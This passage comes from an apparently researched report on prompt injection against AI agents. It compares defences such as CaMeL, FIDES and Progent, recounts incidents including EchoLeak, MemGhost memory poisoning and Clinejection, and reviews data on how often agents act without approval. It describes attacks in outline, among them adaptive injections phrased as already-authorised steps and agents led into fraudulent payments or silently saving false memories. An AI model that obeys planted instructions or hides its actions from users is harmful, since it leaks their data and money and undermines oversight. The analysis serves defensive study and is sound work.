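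Meta's Rule of Two is cruder still, because it applies to a whole session instead of to each value. An inbox agent reads strangers' email and can see private messages, so under the rule it may not send anything without approval. Planted text can't cause a leak or a deletion in that session if software removes every way to send data out or change anything, which requires the developer to have found them all. The agent also loses harmless uses of the tools it gives up. A person would have to approve even an email that sends today's schedule to the user's manager, which CaMeL could allow without approval.

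### Labels that follow the data

Writing the whole program in advance is awkward when the next step depends on what the agent finds. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft design that lets the model work one step at a time.

FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter label:

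readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The software lets the agent send an email only if every recipient may read its contents and no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it.

A single email from a stranger would soon make the whole conversation untrusted, leaving the agent able to do very little. FIDES therefore hides untrusted results in variables, as the dual-model pattern does, and leaves trusted results visible. The model can look inside a variable, but doing so makes the conversation untrusted, and the rules then block consequential actions.

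When a task depends on content hidden from the agent's model, that model can query a second model that has no tools. The query might be whether an email contains a meeting request, with only yes or no allowed as the answer. A stranger can still cause a wrong answer but can't put an instruction in it. If the agent makes k such queries and sees nothing else from the stranger, the stranger can steer it onto at most 2ᵏ paths. Three queries allow at most eight paths, and the agent's model chooses the actions on each.

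The formal guarantee covers only direct flows of information. If an agent emails the bank whenever the user's balance is negative, anyone who sees that an email went out learns something about the balance, even if the email is blank. Costa and colleagues accept this limitation because blocking such inferences would prevent agents from doing most useful work.

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none against FIDES with its rules on. This count leaves out a few cases that AgentDojo scored as successes but that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or blocked.

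The zero is evidence only that the rules work when the labels are right. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, and real developers have no such list to help them label fields correctly. In one banking task, the agent was supposed to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. It judged a large payment suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password. The rules allowed this because amounts counted as trusted, even though in real life a stranger who sends someone money chooses the amount.

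FIDES also completed fewer tasks than the ordinary agent when nobody was attacking, averaging 50% across AgentDojo's four areas compared with 84%. An ordinary agent under the same kind of rules completed 42%. FIDES's advantage over that agent grew with OpenAI's stronger o1 model, which made better use of the variables.

### Permissions that mostly shrink

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a checker between the agent and its tools, without requiring a program written in advance or labels on data. The checker compares each tool call with a list of rules about tool names and settings, and blocks any call that no rule permits. A language model writes the rules for each task.

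In their main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first set of rules allows only a search for that email. The list includes summarizing recent email and posting the summary to the user's Slack (a workplace chat service), so the rule-writing model proposes allowing the tools needed for this too. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing posts only to that user. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox, but the checker blocks this because no rule allows the agent to send email.

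The rule-writing model has to read untrusted text to make these updates, so an attacker can deceive it as well. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles questions of logic exactly, to compare the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that rules P allow, an update from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Permissions can shrink automatically, but someone or something must approve any expansion, so the guarantee depends on the approver. In the example, the approved update at first allowed Slack messages to anyone. Text planted in the right place could have exploited that before the next update narrowed the permission.

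On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.9% of cases without Progent and in 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user by automatically approving every proposed expansion, so the guarantee no longer applied and the low rates depended largely on the rule-writing model's judgement. When a careful person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded on AgentDojo. Only 6% of updates needed approval, which is few enough that a person might read them.

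Narisetty and colleagues then tested Progent against an attacker who knew how it worked. Their injection presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, so that the rule-writing model would permit it.

| AgentDojo area | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
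| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, but this is weak, if encouraging, evidence because Narisetty and colleagues wrote only one attack template by hand and ran it three times on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with eight user tasks in each area. They suspect that the polite wording meant to deceive the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. The workspace tests are not evidence about Progent either way, because no attack worked there even without it. Narisetty and colleagues also work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds its security tools on this approach.

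In this test, Progent reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

Ma and colleagues provide better evidence, because their automated attacker revised its injections over six rounds. It succeeded in 7.7% of attack cases against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, about the same as the fixed attack, and in 52.4% without a defence. The true figure for Progent could be somewhat higher, since the attacker revised its injections against a version that used a different model to write its rules.

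DRIFT, a design that relies on a language model to judge departures from the plan, held up less well. Against it, the same attacker succeeded more than twice as often as the fixed attack on all three main models, for example 9.0% of the time versus 3.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This fits the view that adapting helps attackers most where a model still makes the decision.

### The price in completed tasks

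Ma and colleagues also tested several designs on the same tasks against the same attacker, so their results can be compared fairly. The table pools their AgentDojo results in banking, Slack and travel for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ROPE, a design from August 2026, makes no plan and checks only whether sensitive settings, such as a payee, came from the user. The table also includes PIGuard, a classifier, for comparison.

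| Protection | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack cases that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 of 57 | 16.5% |
| PIGuard | 26 of 57 | 10.5% |
| Progent | 45 of 57 | 4.6% |
| DRIFT | 34 of 57 | 2.8% |
| ROPE | 42 of 57 | 1.5% |
| CaMeL | 22 of 57 | 0.5% |

CaMeL was the safest and the least useful. It reduced the number of completed Slack tasks from 20 of 21 to 4, but the number of completed travel tasks only from 16 of 20 to 12. The difference may arise because the right actions depend on what the agent reads in 43% of the Slack tasks but only 10% of the travel tasks, according to Costa and colleagues' classification.

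This also helps explain why the original CaMeL results look so much better. They included AgentDojo's 40 workspace tasks, only 5% of which depend on what the agent reads, and o3, a strong reasoning model, wrote the programs.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 60 tasks that no agent can fully plan in advance. A shopping agent might reach the checkout, find that it must log in first, and then need a code from the user's email. The web page's instruction to log in is untrusted text, but the agent must follow it to finish the job.

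The next table shows results on these tasks. Li and colleagues ran a fixed attack against GPT-4o, while Ma and colleagues ran their adaptive attacker against the weaker GPT-4o-mini.

| Protection | GPT-4o, tasks completed | GPT-4o, fixed attacks that worked | GPT-4o-mini, tasks completed | GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% | 46.7% | 59.1% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | – | – |
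| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% | 6.7% | 12.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% | 18.3% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | – | – | 43.3% | 2.9% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in Li and colleagues' full comparison, so its perfect security there had no practical value. Progent did little better because it had trouble choosing permissions from a large set of tools, and its mistakes built up until it had blocked almost everything useful.

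These results are partly unfair to the designs. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish without asking the user for confirmation, but several of these systems are meant to ask the user when something unexpected happens. The models were also old. Still, the test conditions roughly match what a company would want from an agent that works alone all night.

ROPE's result is the most promising in the table. It completed nearly as many open-ended tasks as an undefended agent and stopped almost all the attacks. The gap in completed tasks was larger with Gemini 2.5 Flash, at 25.0% for ROPE and 36.7% for the undefended agent. Ma and several of the same colleagues designed ROPE, so an independent test would be very useful. ROPE also protects less than CaMeL does, because it checks only the settings that someone has marked as sensitive.

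### Who writes the rules

All these designs depend on someone specifying what the agent may do. Ma and colleagues didn't run CaMeL on the open-ended benchmark because it would have needed extensive new policies for each group of tasks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly objects that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its rules, and that people make mistakes writing them. If a company forgets that its calendar tool can also email invitations, a checker that enforces the rules perfectly will still let private data out through the calendar.

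The main reply is that a model can write the rules from the user's request alone, before it reads anything a stranger wrote. In Progent, rules drafted this way reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5%, even without later updates. Shi and colleagues also tried several models as rule-writers, and attack success stayed below 5% with all of them. These results are more encouraging than those from CapLite, described earlier, where the rules in three other systems let attacks through for most of the 15 models tested. Many of those models were small, so the quality of the rules probably depends a lot on which model writes them.

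Some mistakes don't come from weak models, though. Most of Progent's failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When people with that knowledge wrote the rules by hand, no attack succeeded. An organisation can write general rules once for all its agents, such as a ban on payments to new accounts, and let a model write the narrower rules for each task.

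Formal verification is a second reply. Progent's solver proves that an update adds no permissions. *CaMeLoT* goes further and checks CaMeL's programs before they run. It uses temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. A rule might require the agent to back up a file before deleting it. Checking in advance can keep an agent from starting a task that it would have to abandon halfway because the next step breaks a rule.

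Verification can prove that software follows its rules, but not that the rules are the right ones. If an organisation forgot to include its calendar tool in the policy, the proof would be correct but the policy would still be incomplete. Short, fixed rules about the worst outcomes are therefore more valuable than long lists that try to describe everything a good agent would do. For example, "Never pay an account that isn't on this list" is easy to write and check.

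### Harm inside the rules

The wrong price list in Bob's case is one of a large group of attacks that none of these designs prevents. In an example from Costa and colleagues, an email tells the second model to produce an empty summary, and FIDES would deliver it as the user requested.

Researchers often leave such attacks out of their scores. Shi and colleagues removed two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel, reasoning that a person reading the same false information would be misled too. That is reasonable for judging Progent, which doesn't claim to stop these attacks, but it means the 1.0% figure doesn't cover every way a stranger can hurt the user. Such attacks probably also explain why Ma and colleagues found that about 5% of attacks on CaMeL succeeded in travel tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, while none succeeded in banking or Slack tasks with any model.

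A developer can reduce the damage from prompt injection by limiting the choices that untrusted text may influence, as in the earlier example of an agent that could book only approved hotels. An investment agent that trades on the news is harder to protect this way. A false report leads to the same kind of permitted trade as a real one, and limiting the size of each trade also limits what the agent can earn.

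### Rules and classifiers in products

The test results above come from prototypes working with simulated tools, but some of the designs are easy to add to existing products. Progent can run as a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its tools, so the user doesn't have to change the agent. Shi and colleagues connected it to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two popular kits for building agents, and to OpenHands, a finished coding agent. The attack success rate fell to around 1% in each. These tests show that Progent works with real software, but not whether customers use it.

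Narisetty and colleagues warn that a deployed version of FIDES treats data as "trusted" if somebody forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but the agent would then stop more often.

Simpler rules are already available commercially. Shi and colleagues point out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer languages for specifying what an account on their cloud services may do. A company can give its agent an account that can read the customer database but not delete it, and the limit holds whatever the agent reads. These permissions are usually too coarse to restrict an agent to the one file a particular task needs, a gap Progent is designed to fill. It is unclear how many companies restrict their agents even this much.

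The safeguards Anthropic describes for its own agents, such as the probes and auto mode discussed earlier, are mainly of a different kind. Auto mode's classifier sits between the model and the tools, as Progent's checker does, but it is a trained model whose judgement can be wrong. Rewording an email may change that judgement, but not whether a payee is on a list.

Classifiers are popular because nobody has to write down in advance what each task needs, so they can monitor the open-ended coding work that CaMeL and Progent handle poorly. Auto mode also had no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, which compares well with the results for many rule-based prototypes. A classifier may be enough protection for an agent whose mistakes cost $50. But if an agent can move $1 million and the company knows in advance whom it is willing to pay, a rule about payees can guarantee that the money goes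 to no one else, which no number of passed tests can do.

Developers can combine a well-trained model with rules that limit its actions. The model can refuse some harmful actions that the rules permit, and the rules still apply when the model is deceived. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4 alone and 0.5% of the time with Progent added.

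## Attacks recorded against agents in use

Reports of attacks on agents in use mix three kinds of evidence. Researchers sometimes demonstrate an attack on a real product, which proves that a weakness existed but not that any criminal used it. Scans sometimes find malicious text planted for agents to read, which proves that somebody attempted an attack but not that any agent followed the text. Only documented losses measure harm directly, and they are the hardest evidence to find and confirm.

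### Demonstrations on real products

The best-known demonstration, EchoLeak, targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how one email from a stranger could make Copilot leak a company's internal files. An employee only had to ask Copilot something that led it to retrieve the email, and the data then left in a web request without anyone clicking anything. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected text and filters to remove links from Copilot's answers, but the attack got past both.

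Aim Security, which found the flaw, reported it in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it in May, and the details became public in June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so it protected every customer at once. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak a "real-world" exploit, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a victim.

Constantin (July 2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four teams had broken AI agents in about ten days and that the attacks shared one flaw. This is limited evidence about prompt injection, because only one team clearly used it, planting false memories by email. Of the other three, one forged a mouse click, one poisoned an open model, and one surveyed the connectors that link agents to other software, rather than carrying out an attack.

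The email attack, MemGhost, targets agents that keep a memory between conversations. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counted it as successful only if the agent saved a false fact or preference, didn't tell the user, and acted on the false memory in a later session. It succeeded in 49 of 56 test cases against the open-source personal agent OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and in 40 of 56 against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code kit and running Sonnet 4.6.

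In MemGhost, an attack tested by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker sent each victim one email and got no feedback. The attacker had trained the attack in advance on an imitation of the victim's agent, so the limit of one attempt did little to protect the victim. The test used real agent software and a real mail server, but the mailboxes were set up for the test and were not real users' inboxes. According to openmatter in *Industry Updates*, OpenClaw objects that the researchers skipped its recommended isolation of mail. A single patch is unlikely to stop MemGhost, because the attack also worked on agents with other designs and other kinds of memory.

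The Hacker News (2026) reports that another extension in the same browser could fake a click in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, and start one of nine preset tasks. Three of those tasks read the user's email, documents or calendar. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, classes it as indirect prompt injection. That stretches the term, since the attacker chooses from a fixed list and supplies no text.

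Manifold reported the flaw on 21 May 2026, and Anthropic still hadn't released a fix on 14 July, 54 days later. Manifold says one line of code would be enough to fix it. By default, the user still has to approve the task before it runs. If the user has turned on "Act without asking" mode, the task runs silently, and Manifold raises its severity rating for the flaw from 7.7 to 9.6 out of 10.

Other companies have moved faster. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes how a researcher at Aikido Security planted instructions in a bug report and made an AI agent on one of Google's software projects reveal its access keys. Google fixed the problem within four days. OX Security reported what it considered a flaw at the core of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, but Anthropic replied that the behaviour was intentional. These cases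 are too few to give a typical repair time, but they show that a repair may depend as much on whether the vendor accepts that there is a problem as on how hard it is to fix.

The weaknesses affect more than one vendor's products. Priyadarshini (2026) reports in *Yet another research breaks the hype bubble for AI browsers* that researchers tricked four of the seven popular AI browsers they tested into handing over personal data. In August 2026, another report described a way to bypass Claude Code's auto mode.

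*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompt injection is turning into a form of malware, which it calls promptware. It divides an attack into seven stages, including getting text to the model, establishing a lasting foothold, spreading to other systems and doing the final damage. It maps 36 prominent studies and incidents and finds at least 21 attacks that went through four or more stages. This shows that elaborate attacks are feasible, but the count combines researchers' demonstrations with real incidents, so it can't show how common they are.

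### Malicious text found in the wild

*AI threats in the wild*, a post by Google, reports a 32% rise in malicious prompt injections on the web between November 2025 and February 2026. Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of websites, for phrases typical of prompt injection. It then used its Gemini model to check whether each match was out of place on its page, and people reviewed the results.

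Google gives no absolute count, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000. The archive's monthly snapshots hold between two and three billion pages, and Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for changes in their size. If the first snapshot held two billion pages and the last held three billion, the count would rise by 50% even if the share of malicious pages stayed the same.

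Many of the injections on these pages were pranks, attempts to keep AI crawlers away, or instructions to recommend the site's owner over competitors. Google found a few attempts to steal data and some to delete the user's files, but most looked like experiments or jokes. It saw no significant use of the advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

That is reassuring about mass attacks on the open web, but less so about skilled criminals. A search for familiar phrases is most likely to miss attackers who deliberately avoid them. The archive also omits most social media, and no web archive would contain a malicious email sent to one company.

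Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that detections of long malicious payloads increased about fivefold between March and May 2026, approaching 1% of observed prompts in May. The summary gives detections as a share of prompts, but not the total number of prompts or the number of attacks that worked.

Check Point Research counted long payloads, which it considers more typical of attacks that arrive through documents or web pages, rather than counting indirect injections directly. In a press release, Check Point says only that the increase is "consistent with" indirect injection becoming routine.

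At such low rates, false alarms can make up a large share of the total. If one prompt in 100 triggers an alarm and the detector wrongly flags one harmless prompt in 200, about half of the alarms are false. In Google's early searches, most matches came from harmless text, such as articles about prompt injection. But a constant error rate can't explain a fivefold rise. Either attacks increased or something else changed, such as the detector or the mix of customers.

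According to Automation Switch, Microsoft reported 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to plant something in AI assistants' memories over 60 days in early 2026. Calculating a rate would require knowing how much material Microsoft examined. Since the attempts came from companies in 14 industries, many were probably marketing, like much of what Google found.

Some attackers want money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One website posed as documentation for a programming library and told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Another impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the genuine site.

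Zscaler tested its own agent on the sites with 26 different models. Four of them made the fraudulent payment. Two others accepted the fake DeBank as legitimate, but no model did so when it could compare the fake with the real site. Zscaler reported no confirmed victims. The 15% that made the payment is a share of models, not of agents in use, so the risk to a typical user could be much lower or higher.

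*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that by August 2026 criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection. Such tools could allow people who lack the skill to write their own attacks to carry them out, although criminals also develop plenty of software that never earns them much.

Several of these counts come from companies with a financial interest in how serious the attacks seem. Check Point, Zscaler and Forcepoint sell protection against them. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports Forcepoint's findings alongside Google's. Google sells both security services and AI agents, so it has reasons both to overstate and to understate the threat. These interests are a reason to want the missing absolute numbers, but they don't justify assuming that the attacks are imaginary.

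### Losses that anyone can document

*Clinejection* (February 2026), by the security researcher Adnan Khan, described an attack on Cline, a coding agent. Text in a bug report could take over an AI agent that sorted Cline's bug reports and lead to the credentials for publishing new versions. About a week later, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an unauthorised version that installed OpenClaw on users' computers without asking. People downloaded the version roughly 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. Khan said that another person had found his test of the attack and used it against Cline.

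The direct damage was small because OpenClaw is ordinary software. The attacker could have installed something that stole passwords instead, so the small loss was due more to the attacker's choice of software than to Cline's defences.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 would be a much larger case than this one if prompt injection had caused it. The cryptocurrency exchange says the hackers used fake job interviews and one of its internal AI tools, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they also tampered with a developer tool. Binance says its AI tools helped the hackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its cryptocurrency wallets, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long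 Intrusion Campaign* (2026).

It is not known whether prompt injection played any part. The hackers may have planted text in something the AI tool read, which would be prompt injection, or they may have taken over an employee's account and given the tool orders as that employee. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance rebuilt systems and cancelled credentials linked to the affected engineers, but those repairs would make sense in either case.

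Until more is known, the Binance theft shouldn't count as a prompt injection loss. At $6.3 billion, it would outweigh all the other losses in the total, so including it wrongly would badly distort the figure. The theft still matters when deciding what access an internal AI tool should have, because the tool helped the thieves regardless of how they gained control of it.

Other serious breaches have involved AI but not prompt injection. Check Point Research describes an attacker who broke into several Mexican government agencies with the help of a coding agent. The attacker had put lasting instructions in the agent's configuration to make it ignore its safety rules. This was jailbreaking, because the attacker was the agent's user.

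### Why many attacks may go unreported

Companies sometimes fix flaws without announcing them. According to a daily.dev summary of an article from The Next Web, Anthropic, GitHub and Google paid researchers for finding flaws in their AI agents but published no advisories. Anthropic paid $100 and GitHub paid $500. People running older versions therefore had no warning, and anyone counting flaws from public advisories would have missed these.

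Victims may also fail to notice an attack. EchoLeak would have looked to the employee like a broken image or link, and MemGhost succeeds only if the user sees nothing unusual. If an agent pays a false invoice, the company's records show an authorised payment, and its accountants may class it as ordinary fraud.

Break-ins that criminals carry out with AI offer a parallel. Check Point Research found that in most of the cases it studied where AI ran the attack, the attackers' own mistakes or the AI provider's monitoring exposed the AI's role. The victims' defenses did not detect it. Those victims weren't running the AI, so a company might be better able to detect an attack on its own agent, but only if it keeps detailed logs of what the agent reads and does.

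Data theft is probably under-reported more than theft of money, because a company that loses $1 million usually notices, even if it misjudges the cause, but may never find out that its agent leaked a contract. If large thefts of money through injected agents were common, some would probably have come to light by now, but leaks could be common and go almost unnoticed.

### Strong protection or weak incentives

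The losses traceable to prompt injection are small compared with what laboratory results might suggest. One explanation is that protection works. Leading models have become much harder to deceive, vendors fixed some serious flaws before anyone is known to have exploited them, and many agents still need approval for consequential actions. Even in Zscaler's test, 22 of the 26 models didn't pay.

The other explanation is that attackers haven't had enough to gain. Suppose 1,000 agents with money to spend read the page advertising the $3 licence key, and 15% of them pay. The attacker earns $450, which is hardly worth the work of building the site and pushing it up the search results. If the agents could spend $300 each and the same share paid, the page would earn $45,000, and the attack would be worthwhile even though the models were no easier to deceive.

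Criminals also have less reason to develop new methods while deceiving people remains profitable. The licence-key site tried to cheat human developers as well as agents, and the Binance thieves used fake job interviews.

Weak incentives are a better explanation than good defences for the low level of serious attacks on the open web. If good defences were stopping determined attackers, Google should have found many serious attempts, including ones that copied published techniques. It found mostly pranks, marketing and simple experiments. Attackers probably didn't hold back because they expected to fail, since several of those techniques had worked on real products and many agents run on models that are still easy to deceive. Google itself says activity is low partly because attacks haven't been worthwhile for attackers. It expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become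 more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

For the best-defended products, protection probably explains more of the low losses. It is hard to say how much, because limits on an agent's powers, such as a spending cap, both protect the user and make the agent less worth attacking. Losses may therefore rise if companies respond to low losses by raising the cap.

Several observations could separate the two explanations.

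| Observation | If protection is working | If attackers have lacked a motive |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attempts on agents in use | Common, but almost all fail | Rare |
| Successful attacks on weakly defended agents with similar powers | Much more common than on well-defended agents | Rare on both |
| Successful attacks per agent after its powers grow but its defences stay the same | Stay low | Rise sharply |
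| Criminals' use of injection tools | Fades as the attacks fail | Grows as agents control more money |

Comparing weakly and strongly defended agents would be especially useful, because models differed so widely in PromptArmor's tests. If shopping agents built on the most weakly defended models suffer no more fraud per dollar spent than those built on the most strongly defended, something other than the models' defences must be keeping losses down. Card issuers could make that comparison if sellers recorded which purchases came from agents and which model each agent used.

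AI companies are best placed to count skilled attempts, since they can search their own logs for attacks their filters blocked. Counting the attacks that got through is harder, because an injection that gets past both the model and the filter may leave behind only an action that looks ordinary. A company would have to trace confirmed frauds and leaks back to what the agent had read, which requires victims to notice the loss and report it.

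## How quickly agents are being given high-stakes powers

The more power agents have, the more attackers can gain from prompt injection, so it matters how quickly people are granting that power. Reports on the subject often fail to distinguish between what agents can do, how many people use them, and what they may do without anyone's approval. High-stakes autonomy depends more on permission than on skill. Similarly, a bank may employ thousands of clerks who know how to wire $1 million, but a fraudster who fools one of them can steal only what that clerk is allowed to send without a second signature.

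### What agents can do

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results, roughly of this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

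Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, and b sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months, or increases tenfold in a year.

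The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

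A time horizon measures how difficult a task is. METR warns that it isn't the length of time an agent can act on its own. A task's difficulty also has little to do with whether an agent is permitted to do it. An agent may do a 27-hour rewrite of a program on a disposable copy, where a mistake wastes only time. Wiring $1 million takes a person two minutes, but a mistake could lose the money.

A 50% success rate is also far too low for most work that people would leave unsupervised. If b is 1, a value chosen only for easy arithmetic, an agent with a 27-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of tasks just under seven hours long and 99% of tasks about 16 minutes long. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks.

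Real work is messier than METR's tasks, too. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success with data OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. Estimates based on METR's measure were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from converting general benchmark scores into METR horizons for the comparison.

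As agents take on longer tasks, users have more reason to give them broader permissions. An overnight job saves little effort if someone has to stay up to approve every command. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, argues that the person reviewing each command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

### How many people use them

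Surveys of AI use at work give only an upper limit on the use of agents, because they also count people who use AI without an agent, such as by asking a chatbot to reword a letter. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily. In December 2026, Fortune reported Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses used AI.

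Figures for agents themselves are patchy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the number of people using Claude Code, its coding agent, doubled between January and mid-February 2026. It also examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own software on Anthropic's models. Software engineering accounted for almost half of these calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

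Counting calls exaggerates the share of agents that work on software, because a coding agent may make hundreds of calls on one job. Even so, the use of agents in finance, sales and customer service was clearly at an early stage when Anthropic sampled the calls in late 2025 and early 2026.

### What agents may do without asking

Coding agents provide the best direct evidence on how people give agents permission to act. Claude Code originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this led to "approval fatigue," in which people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving.

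Many users turned the approval requests off. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The experienced users were still watching, since they interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newcomers. Interrupting works well when an agent goes off course during a long job, but it is much less useful against an injected instruction to send a file, because the agent can send it before anyone can intervene.

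Users' trust in agents seems to have grown separately from the agents' capability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile for how long Claude Code worked without stopping nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median was about 45 seconds. The increase was steady, with no jump when a new model came out. Anthropic concluded that its models could already handle more autonomy than users were giving them, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". The longest stretches shortened somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had arrived.

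By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. About half of command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were broader than they looked. For example, permission to run any Python program lets an agent do almost anything, because the agent can write the program itself.

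Where users still approved actions, the approval often meant little. They accepted 97% of requests to run something but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they could be selective when something seemed worth reading. Anthropic then paid 1,053 testers to do a coding job and, partway through, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 of them refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 requests.

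Auto mode, the classifier that now replaces these requests, blocked 937 of the same commands. Adding human review would have raised the total to 943.

The testers were working in a practice environment with none of their own files at risk, which probably made them more careless than they would be at work. Anthropic was also using the result to justify a change to its product. But even if ordinary users were three times as careful as the testers, they would still let more than half of such commands through. Once a coding agent has asked for approval 50 times in a session, the user's "yes" provides almost no protection.

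The tool calls from other companies' agents look more reassuring. About 80% seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, seemed irreversible. If people were involved in those as often as in the others, roughly 2,200 calls were irreversible and had nobody involved. At that rate of one in 460, an agent making 500 calls a day would take about one such action daily. Most would be minor, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer.

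Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic's checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share was probably below 73%. But the data may also overstate how much risky work agents did unsupervised, because many of the riskiest calls were probably tests, and someone may have reviewed an agent's work later, where Anthropic couldn't observe it.

The 2025 AI Agent Index rated 30 prominent agent products on a scale from level 1, where the user operates the agent, to level 5, where the user only observes. Chat agents were rated 1 to 3, browser agents 4 to 5, and business agents 3 to 5 once a company had deployed them. A level 4 agent may still ask before certain steps, so a high rating doesn't prove that an agent can spend money without approval.

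The ratings are also based on public information, and only 23% of the developers responded when the researchers asked them to check their entries. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had published agent-specific safety documents for only four of the 30 agents.

An agent's permissions can change much more abruptly than its capabilities, because a vendor can change a default. In February 2026, approvals were on by default for new Claude Code users, but since August they have been off by default for new users on most individual and team plans. In late October, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in most of its other apps on those plans.

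Most published figures on permission predate these changes, so they probably understate how often agents now act without approval. But as a measure of *high-stakes* autonomy, the coding figures are too high, because developers do much of their work on copies they can throw away.

### The threshold in each domain

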